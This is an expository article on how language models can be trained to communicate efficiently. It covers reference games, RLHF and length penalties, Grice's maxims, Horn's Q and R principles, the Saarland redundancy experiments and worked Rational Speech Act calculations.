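# Communicative efficiency in language models: being understood in few words

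## Background on reference games and language model training

Communicative efficiency means getting a meaning across without using more words than the listener needs. A host at a university might ask a first-time visitor to come to a meeting "on the eighth floor patio of the computer science building". When the same visitor returns, "on the patio" is enough to identify the same place, because the earlier visit makes the other seven words unnecessary. The example is from *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) by Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, who trained AI models to shorten their messages in a similar way.

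The goal is to be understood in as few words as necessary, since every word takes effort to write and read. "On the patio" would leave a newcomer searching the campus, while the full address would work for someone who was there last week but waste their time. A rule about length alone therefore cannot determine which message is better, because that depends on what the reader already knows.

Researchers call whoever produces a message the speaker and whoever interprets it the listener, even in writing. Listener success is how well the listener recovers what the speaker meant. Cost is the effort needed to produce or read the message, measured in the simplest case by its number of words. The speaker's utility is listener success minus cost, and an efficient speaker aims for high utility. A language model, a program that generates text, is a speaker in this sense whenever it answers someone.

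### The reference game

Most experiments on this problem use a reference game. A speaker and a listener see the same small set of items, called the context. Only the speaker knows which item is the target. The speaker describes the target, and the round (a "trial") succeeds if the listener picks it.

Monroe and Potts (2015), in *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model*, work through a small example with pictures of people. The target has a beard and glasses, but someone else in the set also wears glasses. A speaker who says "glasses" describes the target accurately but doesn't tell the listener which person is meant, while "beard" fits only the target. Both messages are one word long, so "beard" is better only because of the other people in the set.

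People playing reference games often say more than they need to. Monroe and Potts give the example of a speaker who says "the man with the long beard and sweater" when everyone in the set is a man and either the beard or the sweater would have identified the target. They mention several possible reasons, including that speakers may prefer certain kinds of description or want to be safe in case the listener does not reason carefully. Researchers who study language models call using more words than the listener needs "verbosity."

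In notation that follows Vaduguru and colleagues, a context is a set of items C = {c₁, …, cₖ}, and a trial is a triple (c, u, l): the target c, the speaker's message u and the listener's guess l. The trial succeeds when l = c, and the speaker's effort is measured by |u|, the number of words in the message. Their games use four images, so a listener who guessed at random would be right about a quarter of the time.

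Reference games need rules that prevent shortcuts. In a standard game, the two players see the items in different orders, so the speaker can't identify one by its position, as in "the first one". Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, built a version that uses the names of everyday objects instead of pictures. The obvious shortcut there is to repeat the name, so their rules forbid the word and its parts. A speaker describing a dustpan can't say "the pan" but might say "the flat, rectangular thing with the handle that you sweep into". They also fill each set of four with related objects, since a dustpan would be too easy to describe among three unrelated things. Many experiments repeat the same items several times to test whether the partners settle on a short shared expression, called a convention.

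The game can also use ordinary photographs. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) by Wright and Suhr, the target is an object in a photograph, and the listener answers by pointing. The trial succeeds if the point falls inside a box around the object. A very large number of descriptions would pass this test for any given object, and the paper's research problem is finding the shortest one.

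Researchers like reference games because a program can measure both how often listeners succeed and how many words speakers use, without anyone having to judge the prose. Molmo-7B-D, the image-and-text model that Wright and Suhr started from, averaged 15.4 words per description, and human listeners found the target 75.2% of the time. Both measures are needed to see that about a quarter of its descriptions failed despite their length.

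A second attraction of reference games is that a model can act as the listener. Hua and Artzi had found that large models that can read images pick the target about as well as people do. Vaduguru and colleagues could therefore generate their training data from games between two models, then test with human listeners.

The drawback of reference games is their very narrow notion of understanding. The listener only has to choose among a few items already in view. Someone who asks a model to explain a diagnosis or repair a program has no such list, and no single choice shows whether the answer succeeded.

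### How developers train a language model

Training shapes what a model's output is good at, so it matters whether the score used at each stage reflects how well a listener would understand the output and how many words it uses.

Language models read and write text in tokens. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word, so a text usually has somewhat more tokens than words. Research on message length uses both counts.

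**Pretraining.** Developers first take a very large collection of text and adjust the model's numerical parameters so that it predicts each token from the ones before it. The quantity that training pushes down is the sum, over all positions in the text, of

−log P(next token | preceding tokens).

This expression depends only on the text and the model's predictions. It has no term for a listener, so its value is the same whether a reader finds the text clear, baffling or three times too long.

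The effect is easy to see in a base model, which has been through pretraining and nothing else. Asked for the capital of France, a base model may reply with a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions on the web tend to come in lists. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, uses this example to make the point that a base model continues a text rather than answering it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a longer example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of the presidency in two sentences.

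Developers call that further training post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. The methods below come after this step.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict those preferences. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used this procedure for InstructGPT in 2022. Türkoğlu reports that raters preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the earlier GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A rater resembles a listener more than anything in pretraining does, but the rater reports which answer is more pleasing, and that can differ from which answer got the point across in fewer words. Answers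 tend to grow longer under RLHF.

**The KL term.** A reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and training that chases its score too hard can spoil the model. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters among the symptoms. Most RLHF training therefore includes a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

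where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the model as it was at the start. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over answers that the model in training produces, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). An answer to which both models give the same probability adds nothing. If training has raised an answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.5, the difference is log 10, or about 2.3. A larger β holds the model closer to where it began.

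The term should matter more than usual when training pushes the speaker toward brevity. The starting model assigns low probability to clipped strings of words that no ordinary writer would produce, so the term penalizes the speaker for drifting toward them even when the listener in training understands them.

**Preference pairs.** Developers can also train directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same input, one marked as better. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) raise the probability of the better response relative to the other, again with a limit on how much the model may change from its starting point.

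Training data can include a preference for shorter wording without a human judge labeling each pair. Vaduguru and colleagues had a model write several descriptions of the same target and passed each to a listener model. In every pair, they marked the shortest description that the listener understood as better than one that was longer or that the listener did not understand. Hua and colleagues took their pairs from television scripts, where characters often name a thing at length once and more briefly afterwards. For later mentions, they marked the short form as better than a repeat of the long one.

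Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks where a program can check the answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running tests on code, and uses the result as the score. Türkoğlu cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this type of training. Reference games suit the method well because a program can also check whether the listener chose the target.

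A score based on checking the answer is harder to inflate with agreeable padding than a rater's opinion, but it is only as reliable as the check. Verma describes a training run in which the score held steady at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A plain check of correctness also ignores length, so a correct answer gets the same score whether it has ten tokens or ten thousand.

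**The length penalty.** The most direct way to bring cost into training is to take something off the reward for every token. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the simplest version. Writing n for the number of tokens and λ for the cost weight, which says how much one more token counts against the answer,

reward = 1 − λn if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose λ is 0.001. A correct answer of 200 tokens gets a reward of 0.8, and one of 600 tokens gets 0.4. At 1,000 tokens a correct answer gets zero, the same as a wrong one, and a longer correct answer gets less than a wrong one. This is why λ should be small relative to the length the task needs. Other versions penalize length only above a threshold, such as the 4,000 tokens that *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives as an example.

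### The message and the model's reasoning

Much of the work on length penalties, including both of the 2026 papers just cited, concerns the long working that many current models write out before they answer, rather than the answer itself. Türkoğlu reports that DeepSeek-R1, a sister model of R1-Zero, averaged 8,793 tokens of working per problem on a set of competition mathematics questions. Shortening the working saves computing time and may reduce the user's wait, but it does not by itself make the answer quicker to read.

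In the study of communicative efficiency, the message is the text that the listener receives. A model that reasons privately for several thousand tokens and then replies "on the patio" has sent a three-word message.

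## Grice on saying enough and not too much

The classic account of how much a speaker should say is the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which began as a lecture at Harvard in 1967. Grice wanted to explain how people mean more than they say. In his opening example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in a job at a bank, and another person replies that he is doing quite well, he likes his colleagues, "and he hasn't been to prison yet". With the last remark, the speaker says only that the friend has not been to prison, but means something more, perhaps that a bank's money would tempt him. Grice called a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it an implicature.

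Listeners can work out implicatures, Grice argued, because conversation is usually a cooperative activity. People who talk to each other share some purpose, however loose, and each expects the other's remarks to serve it. Grice called this the Cooperative Principle: a contribution should be "such as is required, at the stage at which it occurs", by the purpose of the exchange. More specific rules, which Grice called maxims, come under four headings:

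- **Quantity:** be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than it requires.
- **Quality:** try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false or what you lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly.

People expect much the same of a helper in a practical task. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six. The maxims also differ in how much they matter. Grice remarks that people criticize a long-winded speaker more mildly than one who deliberately says something false.

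### Why the two halves of Quantity conflict

In principle, a speaker can always satisfy both of Grice's maxims of Quantity, because he defines both by what the exchange requires. If the listener needs four screws, four are enough and not too many. But a speaker rarely knows exactly what the listener needs. Grice compares information to money, which people often give without knowing how the recipient will use it. The host who sends directions to the patio can't be sure how much a visitor remembers after a year, and each detail added to prevent confusion makes the message more likely to repeat something the visitor knows.

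"Be brief" is a separate demand from Quantity, which concerns how much information a message contains rather than how many words it uses. A message with exactly the right information can still be too long. Brevity can also conflict with the rest of Manner by making a message obscure. In *Economy and Redundancy in a Dualistic Model of Natural Language*, the linguist Laurence Horn quotes the Roman poet Horace: "I strive to be brief; I become obscure."

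When a speaker breaks one maxim, listeners often suppose that the speaker was trying to keep another. In one of Grice's examples, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France," which is too vague for planning a route. The listener concludes that the speaker does not know the town, since naming one would have meant guessing.

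### Working out an implicature step by step

Suppose a teacher has marked an exam, and a colleague asks how the class did. The teacher answers, "Some of the students passed." The sentence would be true even if everyone had passed, yet the colleague concludes that somebody failed. Following the general pattern that Grice gives, the colleague can reason like this:

1. "All of the students passed" would have been more informative than "some of the students passed", and no longer.
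2. The teacher seems to be cooperating, and knows that the colleague wants to hear about the whole class. There must therefore be a reason for not saying "all".
3. Ignorance is not the reason, because the teacher marked every paper.
4. The likely reason is that "all" would be false, so that saying it would break the maxim of Quality.
5. The teacher can see that the colleague will reason this way and has done nothing to prevent it. The teacher therefore means that not all of the students passed.

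If the teacher had marked only half the papers, step 3 would fail, and the colleague could conclude only that the teacher did not yet know whether everyone had passed. The teacher can also cancel the implicature by adding "in fact, all of them did", without contradicting the first sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses the similar sentence "Some athletes smoke", treats the possibility of cancelling an implicature as a mark of conversational implicature.

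Step 1 depends on "all" taking no more effort to say than "some". The lecture slides *Q and R Principles* give an example in which the more informative sentence is longer. Someone who says "The kitchen is a mess" does not imply that the bedroom is tidy, even though "The kitchen and the bedroom are a mess" would have been more informative. Because the fuller sentence takes more effort to say, the listener can infer little from its absence. Listeners therefore already allow for the effort of speaking when they interpret what a speaker left out.

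### When extra words mislead

Listeners also look for a reason when a speaker says too much. Grice imagines a reviewer who, instead of writing that Miss X sang "Home sweet home", writes that Miss X "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of the song. The reviewer has used 17 words where six would do. A reader who assumes the reviewer is cooperating will look for a difference between this performance and ordinary singing, and will conclude that Miss X sang dreadfully.

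Horn collects many cases of this kind. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" is the ordinary way to report a killing, so "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests that Bart did it indirectly. A newspaper profile of the long-jumper Bob Beamon reported that "his mother's husband" was in prison when Beamon was conceived. Readers conclude that the husband was not the father, since otherwise the reporter would have written "his father".

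Horn adds that a speaker who chooses a longer expression always has a sufficient reason, but the reason varies. For example, another reporter wrote of "male spouses" on a training course for diplomats' spouses. The phrase meant husbands, but it kept attention on the role of diplomatic spouse, which women usually filled. A listener has to guess the reason and may guess wrong.

Grice nevertheless doubted whether the rule against saying too much belonged among the maxims. One objection was that surplus information wastes time but does not make the speaker uncooperative. Grice offered the reply that the surplus may raise side issues or mislead listeners into thinking that it has some particular point. Another doubt was that the maxim of Relation might already have the same effect. Suppose someone asks whether a thing is true, and the speaker says yes, adds that it is certain, and lists the evidence.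 If the extra material seems deliberate, it suggests that the matter is controversial. Grice thought the listener could reach this conclusion just by asking why the extra material was relevant.

### The Saarland experiments

*Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences* (Kravtchenko and Demberg, 2022) examined whether readers draw conclusions from surplus information. In its main example, John comes home with groceries and chats to his roommate Susan about the trip. Susan then tells their other roommate, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Nearly everyone who shops for groceries pays, so the second sentence adds nothing the roommate would not have assumed. The experiment tested whether readers would make sense of the remark by inferring that John does not usually pay.

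They wrote 24 such stories and ran three experiments, each with 700 participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read six of the stories, mixed with four unrelated ones. Two of the six stopped before the conversation between roommates, which gave a baseline. Participants then used a slider from "never" (0) to "always" (100) to rate, for instance, how often they thought John paid the cashier. No participant rated the same story both with and without the remark, so nobody could adjust an answer to fit an earlier one.

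The three experiments differed only in how the speaker delivered the remark. These are the average ratings for ordinary stories, in which nothing suggested beforehand that the character was unusual:

| Form of the remark | Rating without it | Rating with it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 | 13.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 | 10.9 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 | 5.3 |

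Two controls suggest that redundancy caused the drop. In one, the story first explained that John was typically broke and didn't usually pay, so the remark was informative. With the exclamation mark, the rating barely changed, from 48.0 to 45.7. In the other, Susan said "He got some apples!", which nobody could have taken for granted, and the rating for how often John buys apples went from 40.8 to 42.5. So an exclamation mark alone did not make readers think an event was unusual for John. Across the stories, ratings tended to fall further for more predictable events.

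The drop was significantly smaller for the plain remark than for the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. Kravtchenko and Demberg suggest that readers make more effort to find a point when the speaker seems to have intended one. Grice had similarly distinguished a speaker who is wordy on purpose from one who just talks a lot.

The ratings don't fully show what readers were thinking. An average drop of 13 points could come from a few people who changed their minds completely or from many who became slightly less sure. The follow-up study *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?* points out that the earlier work never asked people what they inferred. The participants also read short invented stories in which the remark was meant for somebody else.

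Even so, the results support Grice's reply to the first objection. Readers inferred something about John that nobody had stated, so the extra sentence did more than waste their time. The experiments cannot show whether Susan broke Quantity or Relation, because a remark that tells the listener nothing new is also not obviously relevant.

For a theory of efficiency, the classification matters less than the change in belief. *Integrating Pragmatic Reasoning in an Efficiency-Based Theory of Utterance Choice* (Kravtchenko, 2022) applies this finding to Uniform Information Density, which holds that speakers tend to shorten or omit whatever the listener could predict. The theory explains why a speaker shouldn't cut too much, since the listener might not recover the meaning. It has no comparable penalty for saying too much, because the listener should still recover the literal meaning, perhaps more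 reliably. Kravtchenko objects that redundancy can distort the message as a whole. An unnecessary sentence can therefore reduce utility by making the listener less likely to understand the message, as well as by adding effort.

### Whose effort counts

Grice tells speakers to be brief but says little about whose effort brevity saves. Zipf (1949), in *Human behavior and the principle of least effort*, had already proposed that people in general try to minimize their effort. Powers (1998), in *Applications and Explanations of Zipf's Law*, describes the theory as a competition between the speaker's effort and the hearer's. Horn explains that a language would have a single word for everything if only the speaker's ease mattered, and a different word for every meaning if only the hearer's did.

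Real languages lie in between, and one result is that people shorten the expressions they use often, as when "moving pictures" became "movies". Horn gives an example from the emails of the linguist Ellen Prince, who was having a house built. At first Prince called her existing home "the house" and the building site "the new house". Later, when the new building had become the usual topic, she called it "the house" and her former home "the old house".

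Horn, following the linguist André Martinet, divides the speaker's effort into remembering many words and producing long sentences. Reducing one can increase the other, so the speaker's effort involves a second trade-off. Pidgins, the simplified languages that develop between groups with no language in common, have small vocabularies but need longer sentences.

Horn applies Zipf's opposition to Grice's maxims. Leaving Quality apart, Horn reduces the rest to two principles:

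- **The Q principle** protects the listener: make your contribution sufficient, and say as much as you can. It takes in the first half of Quantity and the rules against obscurity and ambiguity.
- **The R principle** protects the speaker: make only the contribution that is necessary, and say no more than you must. It takes in Relation, the second half of Quantity, and the rules about being brief and orderly.

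This grouping also responds to Grice's second doubt. Horn agrees that the rule against saying too much is not independent, asking what could make a contribution too informative except material that isn't strictly relevant. He keeps the pressure against saying too much as part of R.

In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) argue that an utterance is more relevant to a listener the more worthwhile conclusions it yields and the less effort the listener needs to process it. In their example, Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, calls a dinner host to ask about the menu. The host could truthfully say that they are serving meat, or that they are serving chicken. "Chicken" is more relevant, because everything that follows from "meat" also follows from "chicken", along with the fact that Mary can't eat it. The host could also say that either they are serving chicken or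 72 − 26 is not 46. This tells Mary exactly as much as "chicken", but it is less relevant because she has to do a sum to work out what is being served.

In this theory, a message's length matters only because it affects how hard the listener has to work. A short message can be harder to process than a longer one, as "on the patio" would be for a newcomer. The speaker's effort also matters, since listeners can expect only the most relevant message that the speaker is able and willing to produce.

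The theory also naturally explains the difference between the Saarland experiments. Wilson and Sperber compare a guest who leaves an empty glass where the host will notice it with one who waves it at the host. The host can infer that the first guest might like a drink and that the second clearly wants one, because a deliberate demand for attention leads the host to expect something worth noticing. Susan's exclamation mark would demand attention in the same way.

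### From the maxims to a training objective

A training objective for a language model can take both of its terms from Grice. His demand that speakers be as informative as required corresponds to a reward for listener success, and his demand for brevity corresponds to a penalty on length. Grice also explains why a cooperative speaker would avoid surplus words for the listener's sake, since they can mislead.

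Grice does not say how much an extra word must improve the chance of being understood to be worth including. Suppose that "on the patio" would get an occasional visitor to the right place nine times out of ten, and that the full address, which is seven words longer, would do so 99 times out of 100. Grice's test, a sensible one, is whether the purpose of the exchange requires the extra reliability. If utility is the chance of success minus λ for each word, the full address is better only when λ is below 0.09 ÷ 7, or about 0.013. The maxims do not indicate whether λ should be 0.01, which favors the full address, or 0.02, which favors "on the patio".

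Horn's principles leave the same gap because each depends on the other. Under Q, speakers should say as much as they can given R, and under R, they should say no more than they must given Q. Wilson and Sperber deliberately reject numerical values. They doubt that people calculate scores for effort and effect, partly because calculating would itself take effort, and they think some of the quantities may not be measurable. Their theory ranks messages clearly when one yields more effect for the same effort, or the same effect for less effort.

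Such a ranking is enough for preference pairs when the listener understood both descriptions, since the shorter one can be preferred without setting a value for λ. But when the longer message is also more likely to succeed, the developer again has to weigh brevity against success. A developer who always prefers the message that the listener understood, as Vaduguru and colleagues did, has decided that no saving in words makes up for a failure.

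The maxims also presuppose that speaker and listener share a purpose. Grice required only a common immediate aim, so two people might mend a car together while each plans to drive off and strand the other. But he admitted that quarrels and letters fit his account poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of problems for such theories includes clashes between principles and the fact that speakers often have other goals. Wilson and Sperber argue that communication does not depend on cooperation in Grice's sense, since even a liar wants the audience to find the message worth attending to.

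Grice hoped to show that following the maxims is rational for anyone who cares about exchanging information or influencing others, but he was unsure whether the argument would succeed. A developer can't rely on such an argument for a model, because training could reward something other than the listener's understanding. In a reference game, the rules give both players a common aim because they succeed or fail together.

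A utility based only on success and message length also leaves out Quality, the maxim Grice considered most urgent. If the only bird in a set of four pictures is a toucan, a speaker who calls it "the parrot" will probably still get the listener to pick it, using the same number of words as "the toucan". Both descriptions have the same utility, although "the parrot" is false.

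## The Rational Speech Act model of a speaker's choice

Grice left open how a speaker should weigh informativeness against brevity. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model turns this into a calculation. A speaker chooses a message by predicting how a listener would interpret it, and a listener interprets the message by asking which meaning would have led a sensible speaker to choose it.

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012), a one-page paper on how people describe simple shapes, introduced the model. Its definition of utility included a cost, held constant because the words were all about equally easy to say. *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference* (Bergen, Levy and Goodman, 2016) let longer messages have a higher cost. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) reviewed the experiments that followed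 the original paper.

### The literal listener

Suppose a speaker and a listener can both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker wants the listener to pick the blue square. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) uses this scene to teach the model and allows only one-word messages. Allowing two-word messages as well lets the speaker choose how much to say.

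The calculation starts from a literal listener, who takes words at their dictionary meaning and does not reason about the speaker:

L0(m | u) = T(u, m) · P(m) / Σ T(u, m′) · P(m′)

Here u is the message and m is an item the speaker might mean. T(u, m) is 1 if the message is true of the item and 0 if it is false, and P(m) is how likely the listener thought the item was before hearing anything. The sum runs over all the items. If every item was equally likely beforehand, the listener simply divides belief equally among the items that fit:

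| Message | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "circle" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "blue square" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Real listeners reason more than the literal listener does, but Goodman and Frank explain that the model needs a simple listener somewhere, because otherwise the speaker would be reasoning about a listener who reasons about the speaker, and so on without end. The ordinary meanings of words also enter the calculation through the literal listener.

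### The speaker

The speaker's utility is

U(u; m) = ln L0(m | u) − C(u)

where ln is the natural logarithm and C(u) is the cost of the message. The logarithm is zero when the listener is certain of the right item and falls as the listener becomes less sure. With the sign reversed, it is the surprisal of the target: how surprised the listener would be to learn which item the speaker meant.

Bergen and colleagues assume only that cost rises with the number of words. The simplest version charges a fixed amount c for each word. This c is a cost weight like λ in the patio example, except that the speaker weighs it against the logarithm of a probability. For the blue square, the utilities are:

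- "blue": ln ½ − c, or about −0.69 − c
- "square": the same
- "blue square": ln 1 − 2c, or −2c

The second word is worth adding when −2c is greater than −0.69 − c, that is, when c is below ln 2 (about 0.69). ln 2 is the gain from halving the number of items the listener has to consider. A third word, as in "plain blue square", would subtract another c without helping the listener.

The logarithm also prevents the speaker in the model from ever using a false message, such as "the parrot" for a toucan. A false message gives the target a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

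People don't always choose the best available message. The model therefore gives each message a probability that grows with its utility:

S1(u | m) = exp(α · U(u; m)) / Σ exp(α · U(u′; m))

The sum runs over all the messages the speaker could have used, and α is the rationality parameter. At α = 0 the speaker picks a true message at random, and as α grows the speaker chooses the one with the highest utility more often.

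With c = 0.2 and α = 1, the calculation for the blue square goes as follows:

1. The utilities are −0.89 for "blue", −0.89 for "square" and −0.40 for "blue square".
2. Raising e to each of these gives 0.41, 0.41 and 0.67, which add up to 1.49.
3. The speaker says "blue square" with probability 0.67 ÷ 1.49, or 0.45.

With α = 4, each utility is multiplied by four before the second step. The three numbers become 0.028, 0.028 and 0.202, and the probability of "blue square" rises to 0.78. If c is 1 instead, the utilities are −1.69, −1.69 and −2, and the probability at α = 4 is only 0.13. The table gives the probability of "blue square" for a wider range of values:

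| α | c = 0.2 | c = ln 2 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The cost determines which message is best, and α determines how reliably the speaker chooses it. At α = 1, even a speaker with a low cost per word stops after one word more than half the time.

Scontras and colleagues point out that the speaker's rule multiplies three factors, which they match to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. A message's weight is its truth value (1 or 0), times one over the number of items it fits, times a factor that shrinks with cost, all raised to the power α. At c = 0.2, before the power is applied, each word multiplies the weight by 0.82, while ruling out half of the remaining items multiplies it by 2. The speaker can therefore trade brevity for informativeness, but never chooses a false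 message, because its weight is zero whatever the other factors are.

### The pragmatic listener

The last step is a listener who reasons about the speaker, using Bayes' rule:

L1(m | u) ∝ P(m) · S1(u | m)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to." The listener computes the right-hand side for each item, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose this listener hears only "blue". A speaker with c = 0.2 and α = 4 would say "blue" about 11% of the time for the blue square but only 4% of the time for the blue circle, because "circle" alone identifies the circle. The listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for the literal listener. With α = 1, the probability falls to 0.56, because a less reliable speaker's choice of words is weaker evidence.

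The listener's prior expectations also matter. If the listener already thought the blue circle three times as likely to come up as the blue square, they would still favor the circle after hearing "blue", because the speaker is only about 2.6 times as likely to say "blue" for the square as for the circle.

Bergen and colleagues extend the reasoning with a second speaker who anticipates the pragmatic listener, a second listener who anticipates that speaker, and so on. For the second speaker, "blue" alone works 72% of the time, so adding "square" is worth only ln(1 ÷ 0.72), or about 0.32, compared with 0.69 for the first speaker. A speaker needs to say less as it can rely more on the listener to draw inferences.

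It is unclear how far people carry this reasoning. Goodman and Frank report that in several experiments, participants did no better than chance when the right answer required deeper reasoning. In a later, more complex experiment, about 15% of participants showed some sign of such reasoning.

### What the listener learns from cost

Cost also affects what a listener infers. In the exam example, the colleague took "some" to mean "not all" because the teacher didn't say "all". But the teacher didn't say "some but not all" either, which by the same logic would suggest that everyone passed. Linguists call this the symmetry problem.

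Bergen and colleagues solve this problem by giving longer expressions a higher cost. If the three expressions have equal costs, the two inferences cancel, and a colleague who hears "some" gives "all" and "not all" equal probability. At 0.2 per word, "some but not all" has a cost of 0.8 and "all" has a cost of 0.2. A speaker who means "not all" then has a good reason to avoid the long expression and say "some", while a speaker who means "all" has no such reason, because "all" is as short as "some". With α = 4, the colleague who hears "some" gives "not all" a probability of 0.87.

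The basic model can't explain another inference that involves length. "John has the ability to finish the homework" is a longer way of saying "John can finish the homework", and listeners tend to take the longer sentence as a hint that John won't. In the model, two messages with the same literal meaning differ only in cost. The speaker uses the longer one less often by the same factor, whatever they mean. That factor cancels when the listener applies Bayes' rule, so the listener interprets both messages the same way. Bergen and colleagues prove that this holds at every depth of reasoning.

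They fix this by letting the speaker and listener start out unsure what the expressions mean and work out the meanings as part of their reasoning. Without a change of this kind, the only disadvantage of extra words is the effort they take. That conflicts with Horn's example of Black Bart, who "caused the sheriff to die", and is hard to reconcile with the Saarland experiments, in which a redundant remark changed what readers believed.

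### How well the model fits people

Frank and Goodman tested the original model on 745 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw three objects that could differ in color, shape and texture. In every set, two of these features varied, and the experiment covered seven possible patterns of overlap. Participants placed bets, dividing 100 units among the options, and each of them did one of three tasks:

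- In the speaker task, 206 people bet on which of two words someone would use for a marked object, such as "blue" or "circle".
- In the listener task, 263 people read that a speaker had used a certain word and bet on which object the speaker meant.
- In the salience task, 276 people read that a speaker had used a word they did not know, and bet on the object anyway. This measured P(m), how likely each object was to come up before the word gave any information.

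The speakers' average bets correlated with the model's predictions at r = 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The listeners' bets correlated with the full model's predictions at 0.99 but with salience alone at only 0.19, so the listeners were using the word as the model predicts. Some predictions were easy because the word was true of only one object. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the listener correlation was 0.87.

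Frank and Goodman set α to 1 in advance rather than tuning it to get these results. Goodman and Frank report that a close replication reproduced the basic findings and that a study of more complex spatial descriptions also supported the model, though with noisier fits.

However, the experiment was a narrow test of efficiency, because participants chose between single words of equal cost and could not say "blue square". The high correlations support the success term of the utility but do not test the cost term.

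### People describe more than they need to

When speakers can say what they like, they often include words the basic model would leave out. In a set with a big blue pin, a big red pin and a small blue pin, "the small pin" is enough to pick out the last one. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people in such cases added the color 79% of the time. When color alone was enough, as for the big red pin, they added the size only 7% of the time. Engelhardt and colleagues, among others, had concluded from findings like these that speakers are not economical.

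The basic model can't produce the pattern because "small" and "small blue" both lead the literal listener to the right pin with certainty, so the extra word gains nothing. The longer message would be more likely only if it had a lower cost than the shorter one, which Degen and colleagues dismiss as implausible.

Goodman and Frank suggest in reply that RSA is mainly a theory of what listeners assume about speakers. A listener may interpret a message as if the speaker were rational even if real speakers are hurried and careless.

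Degen and colleagues defend the model as an account of speakers. They let T(u, m) take any value between 0 and 1, instead of assuming that a word is either true or false of an object. People may disagree about which pins are small but mostly agree about which are blue. In their worked example, "small" has the value 0.8 for the small pin and 0.2 for a big one, and "blue" has 0.99 for a blue pin and 0.01 for a red one. The value of a two-word message is the product of its words' values. The literal listener picks the small blue pin with probability 0.48 after "small" and 0.50 after "small blue".

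These probabilities come from raising e to each value before scaling. The equation as Degen and colleagues wrote it scales the values directly, which gives 0.67 and 0.80. Either way, "blue" now helps, because it makes up for the vagueness of "small". For the big red pin, adding "big" to "red" gains almost nothing if the values are scaled directly, and reduces the probability from 0.57 to 0.52 if they are exponentiated first. With an α of 30 and no cost, the speaker in the example adds color 79% of the time and size 7% of the time. These rates match the figures above because Degen and colleagues chose the values 0.8 and 0.99 to fit them.

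A better test is Degen and colleagues' own experiment, in which 58 pairs of people played a reference game over the internet. The speaker typed freely into a chat box and the listener clicked on an object. Across 2,076 messages, speakers again added unnecessary color words more often than size words. They also added more unnecessary words when the objects in view were more varied, and this effect was much larger for color. The fitted model's predictions correlated with the observed proportions in each condition at r = 0.99, and at 0.85 when they also separated the results by object.

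Graded meanings also account for why people rarely say "yellow banana" when there is only one banana in view, but almost always say "blue banana". With hypothetical values of 0.9 for how well the word "banana" fits a yellow banana, 0.35 for a brown one and 0.1 for a blue one, the model adds the color with probabilities of 0.05, 0.71 and 0.96. *Modeling cross-linguistic production of referring expressions* (Waldon and Degen, 2021) combined graded meanings with a speaker who plans the message step by step instead of comparing whole descriptions.

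*A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) derives a similar balance between being understood and saving effort, but places the uncertainty in the listener rather than the words, modeling how likely this particular listener is to recover the meaning. The two accounts should differ when the same speaker describes the same pin to different people. If word values are fixed, the description should stay the same, but a speaker who tracks the partner should say less to someone who has proved quick to understand.

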